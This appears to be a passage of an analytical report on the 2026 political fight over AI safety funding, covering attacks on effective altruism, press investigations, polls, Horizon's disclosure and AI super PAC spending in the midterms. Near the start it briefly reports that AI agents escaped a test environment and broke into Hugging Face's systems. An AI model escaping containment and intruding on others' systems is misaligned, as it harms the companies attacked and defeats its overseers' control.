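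Other critics gave much larger figures. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post story about a report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group. The report claimed that a network around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion. According to the story, $611 million of the network's money had gone to candidates, dark-money groups and AI safety organizations. That is about a tenth of the total, and Coefficient Giving also funds global health and farm animal welfare, so most of the $5.9 billion presumably did not pay for warnings about AI.

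### The administration's campaign of September 2026

The argument became much more prominent after a series of alarming events. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that experimental AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A week later about 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in favor of slowing automated AI development. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning on X that drew more than 173 million views. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also called for a slowdown.

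Trump rejected the idea within days. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that on 14 September Trump told Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI would not take over the world and that "The whole thing is a hoax." On social media, Trump compared fears of AI to "Russiagate" and to his own impeachments. The Pentagon's technology office posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and the White House reposted it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who heads that office, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology.

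*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) includes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among these critics, quoting his complaint about "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to "strong arm" the military. Hegseth wrote those words in February, before the debate over a slowdown began. He was attacking Anthropic's conditions in a dispute over whether the Pentagon could use the company's model Claude without restrictions. The Pentagon therefore already had its own reasons for associating Anthropic with EA.

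By this point, the argument had little to do with funding. Trump, Hegseth and Michael mentioned no grant, fellowship or donor in these statements, and treated EA as a foreign-sounding creed that a patriot should reject. No citation or borrowed fact in the statements connects them to Politico. Sacks, who had left the adviser's post but still advised Trump, kept closer to the older argument. He repeated his phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that he had suggested someone "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation.

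A memo that circulated in the White House later that month combined arguments about money with arguments about belief. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it and reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that a Trump political adviser from outside the White House had written it. The adviser claimed that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it put "shrimp over families", a reference to some members' concern for shrimp welfare. Under the title "The Anthropic knot", the adviser listed Amodei, his sister Daniela and her husband's past leadership of a philanthropy. Bordelon had reported the marriage in 2023, but it was public knowledge, and the passages that Curi and Caputo quote cite nobody. The adviser also brought up abortion and veganism without directly connecting either to Amodei.

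Anthropic's leaders denied the association. Daniela Amodei had told Wired that "I don't identify with that terminology", and Dario Amodei has insisted in interviews that he is not a member. These denials address the label, not how much EA shaped the company. Scribner cites Time magazine's finding of deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders. Those ties don't show that Dario Amodei's warnings were wrong, or that he made them for EA's sake.

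### Anthropic as the beneficiary

In 2023 the critics in Bordelon's reporting feared that licensing would help the leading AI companies in general. Three years later, the company accused of benefiting was usually Anthropic alone. Curi and Caputo's sources explained this by saying that Trump's allies found Amodei an easy target because of his politics and his focus on safety. Economics doesn't explain why Anthropic was singled out, because a slowdown that protected the leading companies would protect more than one of them. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also called for a slowdown, as had Musk, who owns a competitor.

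The growing value of Moskovitz's Anthropic shares also gave rise to a new and widely circulated kind of argument. In one example, Bass (2026) wrote on X that the shares, now held by Moskovitz's foundation Good Ventures, had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about sixteen months. Good Ventures supplies much of Coefficient Giving's money, and Bass reasoned that the groups it supports cannot afford to see Anthropic fail. He concluded that this put METR "on Anthropic's payroll". METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Amodei had proposed it as an outside evaluator.

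The payroll claim repeats the mistake Cruz made in 2024 when he called Open Philanthropy the companies' charitable arm. Even by Bass's account, the money comes from a shareholder's foundation, and Anthropic does not decide who gets it. But the worry about a conflict of interest is better founded than it was in 2023, when Moskovitz could answer that he would give any profit away. Now the donations themselves create the conflict, because a richer Anthropic means more money for AI safety groups. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of funding depends on two AI companies selling shares to the public.

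At least one of the groups criticized Anthropic just before the share sale, which is not what we would expect if this dependence controlled what they said. The Center for AI Safety, which had earlier taken millions from Open Philanthropy, timed a November press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), to the coming sale. In it, the center joined a statement accusing the company of racing to build AI that improves itself. The center's director has also advised Musk's xAI, so this is not a perfect test of independence, but a network that existed to enrich Anthropic would hardly have allowed the release.

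### The press investigations

Several publications examined the funding in the weeks after Coxon resigned. On 17 September, the Washington Examiner published Crozier's (2026) argument, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. "Allies" is a loose term that can cover an investor, a former colleague or someone who simply agrees with the company.

The same newspaper, the Washington Examiner, had also used the argument against bills in Republican states. *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* examines the Secure AI Project and Encode, the youth organization that had co-sponsored SB 1047 as Encode Justice. Nick Beckstead, who leads the Secure AI Project, had spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, and his group does not publish its donors. Adam Billen of Encode replied that it is nonpartisan and works with both parties at every level of government,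 and the Secure AI Project said it was proud to support legislators of both parties. Neither reply addresses the groups' funding. Still, the article's evidence does not explain why Republican legislators would want the bills, and the fight over the moratorium had shown that they could have reasons of their own.

The most detailed of these investigations, Wang's (2026) *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, appeared in a conservative student publication at Stanford. Wang argued that EA-affiliated people had used the Hugging Face incident, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation in a "premeditated effort" to win support for a slowdown. His best evidence concerns the letter, which received organizational support from two nonprofits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards. He traced both to EA through their funders and their leaders' careers.

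Some of the connections Wang drew are weak. Guidelight's Page Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, but Hedley joined in 2024, more than a year after FTX collapsed. Hedley's colleague Steven Adler had worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress, so his work there is weak evidence of a conspiracy against it. Wang also noted that employees and committees tied to Anthropic ranked high among the donors to Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, who introduced AI bills two days after the incident, but Obernolte had been sponsoring AI safety legislation since 2024.

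Two funded groups did help organize an open letter, and the letter disclosed their help. This is ordinary advocacy, and it does not show that anyone planned the Hugging Face incident or Coxon's resignation, or that 1,300 employees signed something they did not believe. Wang's sources are campaign finance records, career profiles and the organizations' own websites, so his article parallels Bordelon's work but does not appear to take any facts from it.

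The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) instead revives Cruz's comparison of AI safety to censorship. It attacks METR for working with RAND and objects that RAND gets more than half its funding from the federal government, which is nearly the opposite of the complaint that private donors control RAND.

### The Midas Project's study of the backlash

Supporters of AI rules asked the same question about their opponents. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) is a study for the Midas Project, an advocacy group that watches AI companies. Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and find dozens of accounts promoting the backlash. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling EA a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticizing METR. All nine had been around for a long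 time, and all spiked just after Coxon resigned.

Johnston concluded that an overlapping set of accounts with ties to the White House and the AI industry had produced and amplified much of the material. He said they included the pro-industry advocacy group Innovation Council Action, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, later strengthened the part about Innovation Council Action by finding a Utah company filing that listed two senior executives of Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures, among the group's three directors. Craft replied that it was neither a donor nor involved, and that employees may sit on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity.

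Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, a Midas Project investigation from November, identified more than 80 influencers who had probably been paid to post links to mostly pro-industry articles, including attacks on "AI doomers". Some of those campaigns shared connections with Innovation Council Action. The investigators had to infer the payments because most of the posts carried no disclosure.

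The September study cannot establish that the backlash was a coordinated campaign. Johnston searched for accounts that pushed the narrative and then examined who they were, so he cannot say what share of all criticism came from people with industry ties. He did not compare their posts with those of safety advocates, which would surely have spiked in the same week. Dozens of people who dislike AI regulation would probably have responded at once to a thread with 173 million views even if no one had organized them. Johnston also found heavy posting by commentators with no known industry ties, and by some on the left who dismiss safety fears as company hype. He conceded that well-funded groups were also promoting warnings about AI.

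His study is most useful as a check on the funding argument's logic. If paid promotion made a claim false, both sides' claims would be false, which is impossible because AI either is dangerous enough to need regulation or isn't.

### What the polls can and cannot settle

A Politico poll in September 2026 found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Forlini cited it as a sign that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the administration's campaign began, but the poll came too early to show this. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) both covered the result on 16 September, two days after Trump's remark to Huang. The pollsters must therefore have done most or all of their interviews before many people could have heard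 the administration's message. A single poll also cannot show a change in opinion.

The result weakens one defense of EA donors. In 2025 Adelstein told Fortune that most people worried about cheating, bias and jobs, while the billionaires talked about something else. By September 2026 a majority shared at least some of the billionaires' concern. Sacks could take this as proof that their money had changed public opinion, but the public had also just seen AI agents break into a company and several industry leaders ask to slow down.

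Later polls have similar problems. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival. That is ten points higher than Politico's figure, but the gap may reflect the wording, because being "concerned" about a threat is not the same as rating it moderate or worse. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews from 18 to 21 September, found that 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, against 29% of Republicans. Trump may have persuaded some Republicans that the danger was a hoax, or they may have worried less to begin with. To tell which, a pollster would need to have asked members of both parties the same question before and after 14 September, and preferably to have shown a random half of them the administration's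 message.

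## How safety organizations changed their disclosure, funding and alliances

In 2023 Politico quoted two ethics experts on what should change at Horizon. David Skaggs wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from, and Tim Stretton thought fellows should not work on issues in which their funder had policy interests. Outsiders have since learned much more about Horizon's money, mostly from tax filings, but its fellows have kept doing the kind of work Stretton objected to.

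### Who pays, and what fellows work on

Tax filings now show roughly how much of Horizon's money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. Grantable counts $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024, including $11.8 million, or 39%, from the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. Their share could be higher, because more than a third of the total came through the two charities that pass on money for unnamed donors. Horizon deserves little credit for this disclosure, since US law requires funders to report such grants.

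Horizon has not become more specific about its donors. In November 2023 The Chronicle of Philanthropy named two other supporters, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. Two years later Horizon said only that its "many donors" span the ideological spectrum, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The fundsforNGOs directory entry *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026) names no donors but says Horizon accepts no government or corporate money. That policy does not address Stretton's concern about a private donor with ties to AI companies.

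Nothing came of his other request. The Washington Examiner found one fellow who had supported export controls while working for the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who had researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Many effective altruists favor such controls. A third fellow worked for Senator Jim Banks, who introduced a bill to give American customers priority for advanced chips. Banks's office would not say whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Horizon replied that host offices decide what fellows do. It had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats.

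Stretton's rule would be hard to follow as he stated it, because Open Philanthropy had views on most of AI policy and an AI fellow who obeyed the rule would have had little left to work on. Horizon could instead have asked fellows not to work on bills that affect a company in which a major donor holds shares. Horizon already turns away donors who seek particular policy outcomes, but that policy doesn't cover donors' investments.

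Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, as it stood in 2025, required staff who investigate grants to list relevant relationships and financial interests at least once a year. The organization's lawyers could then require an independent reviewer or take the person off the grant. The policy covered Open Philanthropy's own staff, so it did not apply to fellows paid by a grantee.

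The clearest changes involved individuals. In October 2023 a RAND spokesperson defended Jason Matheny's seat on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, telling Bordelon that RAND had reviewed it for conflicts and that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee". Matheny left the trust that December, to preempt conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to Anthropic. Critics had raised that problem two months earlier, so the reporting may well have contributed. Luke Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board in May 2024. The company said he wanted to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, and only the timing suggests another reason. Holden Karnofsky, by contrast, left Open Philanthropy in 2024 and later joined Anthropic.

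No comparable change is publicly known at Encode or the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. US law lets lobbying nonprofits like the Action Fund keep their donors' names out of public filings. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for reporters to cover AI in newsrooms, has a problem similar to Horizon's because Open Philanthropy was among its funders. Tarbell names its main funders and says they have no control over coverage, but nonprofit newsrooms commonly do the same, so this is weak evidence that it was responding to Politico.

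### Moskovitz's shares and the grantmaker's new name

Moskovitz responded most directly to the charge of self-interest. In 2025 he moved his Anthropic stake, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. The Washington Examiner reports that he wanted to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

The transfer fulfilled his earlier promise to give away any profit, but only a sale would have ended his foundation's financial interest in Anthropic's success. A sale would also have meant missing a large gain, if the later estimate of $7.7 billion for the same stake is right.

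Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving that November. It said that it now worked with many donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna, and that the "co" in the new name stood for collaboration. This explanation is believable because Muehlhauser had described the same shift about a year earlier. He wrote that Open Philanthropy regularly advised more than twenty other philanthropists and had helped move tens of millions of dollars of their money in the past year to groups working on catastrophic risks. The organization may also have wanted to drop a name that its opponents had made notorious, but the only evidence for this is the timing, and the change came two years after Politico's first article. The new name gave little protection. Ten months later, Mizell (2026) made the funding argument against Coefficient Giving on Fox News's site, in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism'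 network tied to AI regulation push*.

Muehlhauser wanted to correct what he saw as misconceptions about Open Philanthropy. He said that AI made up a minority of its giving, and most of its AI money went to training people and basic research, with less going to groups that promote particular policies. Grantees often disagreed with Open Philanthropy and with one another, and some doubted that AI poses a catastrophic risk. He also conceded that some organizations might prefer funders without its connections to AI companies, which comes close to accepting part of Bordelon's argument.

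One critic replied that Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, and that a group could lose its grant for publicly criticizing Moskovitz. Muehlhauser rejected the figure, particularly for his own AI policy team. If the critic was even roughly right, a grantee that lost Good Ventures' support would have struggled to replace it, no matter how many other donors Open Philanthropy advised.

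### New allies after SB 1047

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 started an argument among the bill's supporters about whom to work with next. Rob Wiblin, a host of the EA-aligned podcast *80,000 Hours*, asked on X whether people worried about existential risk should join a "popular front" behind one large bill that would also deal with disinformation, AI ethics and the concerns of unions and actors. Encode had already tried something similar by recruiting more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to support SB 1047, including some who dismissed the possibility of catastrophe.

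Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, also disliked this plan. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* he warned that AI safety could become "just another generic left-wing cause" and lose the enthusiasm for technology that he valued in it. He suggested breaking the bill into smaller parts, such as whistleblower protections and transparency requirements for the leading companies.

California's next law, SB 53, looks more like Ball's suggestion than Wiblin's. Newsom signed it in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Scott Wiener, who also wrote the vetoed bill, said he had drawn on recommendations from an expert group that Newsom convened after the veto. The veto therefore explains SB 53's narrower scope better than the funding argument does.

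The sponsors also changed between SB 1047 and SB 53. Encode and Economic Security California Action stayed, but the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety, whose millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy had been the opponents' best evidence in 2024. If supporters hoped to avoid that attack, the Secure AI Project was an odd choice, because it has its own ties to Open Philanthropy and keeps its donors private. Outsiders can therefore learn less about the money behind SB 53 than about the money behind SB 1047.

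In national politics the new allies were often conservative. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose amendment removed the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, objected that the moratorium would let technology companies keep exploiting children. That October the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The signers included the Trump ally Steve Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. Few people would associate these signers with effective altruism, so their support made it harder to call the cause one donor's project.

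Muehlhauser sought out conservatives because, he wrote, most people in AI policy were personally left of center and had left-leaning contacts, which made work with conservative audiences "especially urgent and neglected". Republicans had also just won the White House and both houses of Congress, which would have been reason enough without Politico's reporting. He acknowledged that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-center advocacy, but said other donors were willing to fund it. By July 2026 a newer group, Public First Action, was spending $15 million to win Republican support for AI safeguards, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*.

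Many people stopped calling themselves effective altruists. An insider's essay, *The soul of EA is in trouble*, describes a "tidal wave" of people who now say only that they work on AI safety, because they want broader political alliances than "a niche ideology" allows. Opponents' attacks on EA gave them another reason to drop the label, but the movement was already cautious about its image before Politico's series. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, dates its "PR mentality" to the collapse of FTX in November 2022.

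### Open spending on elections

The largest change came in the 2026 midterms, when supporters of AI rules began paying for campaigns in response to a threat from industry. In August 2025, investors and executives had launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates). *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the PAC had more than $100 million from the firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and that it aimed to discourage politicians from regulating AI.

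*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that by 6 November 2026, industry-side super PACs had spent $27.9 million and those favoring AI rules had spent $44.4 million. The $44.4 million combines spending by two camps. The Public First network fears catastrophe from advanced AI and supports candidates in both parties. The other camp, which Gage calls "AI populists", objects mainly to who controls the technology and wants to make the industry's money a liability for any candidate who takes it.

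| Network | Main sources of money | Results in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Lost three competitive races, in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina; won safe seats and one Florida district |
| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to its nonprofit; Dario Amodei and Anthropic researchers | All four Democrats named by Gage won; four of five Republicans lost |
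| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI company employees, two teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Every candidate they opposed lost |

The spending totals are approximate. Hashim and Irwin reported that Leading the Future and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million by mid-October. Gage gave a lower figure for the whole industry side three weeks later, so they must have counted differently. Gage relied on a tracker run by Transformer, which the Tarbell Center publishes, but the tracker uses federal filings that anyone can check.

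Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected, and a spokesman for Conway said Conway regretted donating. The group still had more than $20 million in October.

### What the results say about voters

Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that Public First called the outcome "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But most of the Republicans Public First backed also lost. Democrats gained more than forty House seats, so a super PAC that mainly backed Democrats or mainly opposed Republicans was likely to do well whatever voters thought about AI.

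The national swing matters most when judging the populists' perfect record. Gage counts eleven defeated targets, but that includes Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten targets were Republicans. Only the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, is hard to attribute to the swing.

Molly White, who tracks technology money in politics, made a similar point about the industry. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together and found that most of their races were in safe seats. Their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White argued that their unbeaten record in safe seats was not evidence of their power.

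Results in individual races were mixed. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. Bores lost his primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also supports "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. In Florida's 25th district, the industry's candidate, Democrat Jared Moskowitz, beat a Republican whom Public First supported. Wiener won a seat in Congress with Public First's help, two years after Newsom vetoed his bill.

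Local ballot measures are better evidence of opinion because voters were deciding on a question, not a candidate. Voters went against data centers on 40 of 41 measures across ten states. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win. But a person can vote against a data center because of electricity bills without thinking about extinction. The NBC exit poll, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, has the same weakness because it asked about both together.

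Campaign advertising also points to ordinary grievances. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found 136 federal and governors' races with ads about holding technology companies to account. The ads most often linked the companies to the cost of living or to corruption, though some candidates warned of AI's dangers. Tech Oversight, which wanted Democrats to win, argued that campaigns test their messages before paying to air them, which is a fair reason to think strategists expected the theme to work. One ad attacked Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska over tax breaks for Meta. He was the only Republican on Gage's list whom Public First helped to win, so the industry's critics disagreed about whom to oppose.

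### The trouble with Anthropic's money

The move into elections gave opponents better evidence for the suspicion that safety rules serve a leading AI company. Ted Cruz was wrong to call Open Philanthropy the AI companies' charitable arm, but Public First Action has taken $40 million directly from Anthropic.

Public First's defenders can point out that its opponents also got their money from people who run or finance AI companies, which makes it hard to discredit only one side for taking industry money. They can also point out that Public First wants binding rules for all the leading developers, including Anthropic. This is a weaker defense, because Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and may prefer rules that it already meets and its rivals do not. Public First would show its independence more clearly by supporting a bill that Anthropic opposed.

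People within the movement have long been concerned about such ties. On the EA Forum, a discussion site, a reader of *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA* accused Politico of bad faith but thought that funders' closeness to AI companies deserved discussion. The reader cited the activist Holly Elmore, who had said that many EA institutions would not pay for public campaigns to pause AI because they feared losing influence with the companies. The critics Bordelon quoted had the opposite complaint, that the donors were pushing too hard.

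Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 sharpened the dispute. It made many employees with EA sympathies very rich, which Shultz (2026) complained about in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*. Torres (2026) had predicted in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that the listing would send billions of dollars to EA. Both write as opponents of the movement, but Williams (2026), who shares EA's fear of advanced AI, made a similar criticism in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, which the magazine AI Frontiers published on the day of the listing. Williams argued that EA had grown too close to the companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that "humanists" should lead instead. The magazine has also run an essay by Dan Hendrycks, who warned that utilitarians at AI companies might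 risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful machines. Opponents of SB 1047 had treated Hendrycks's center as an instrument of EA donors.
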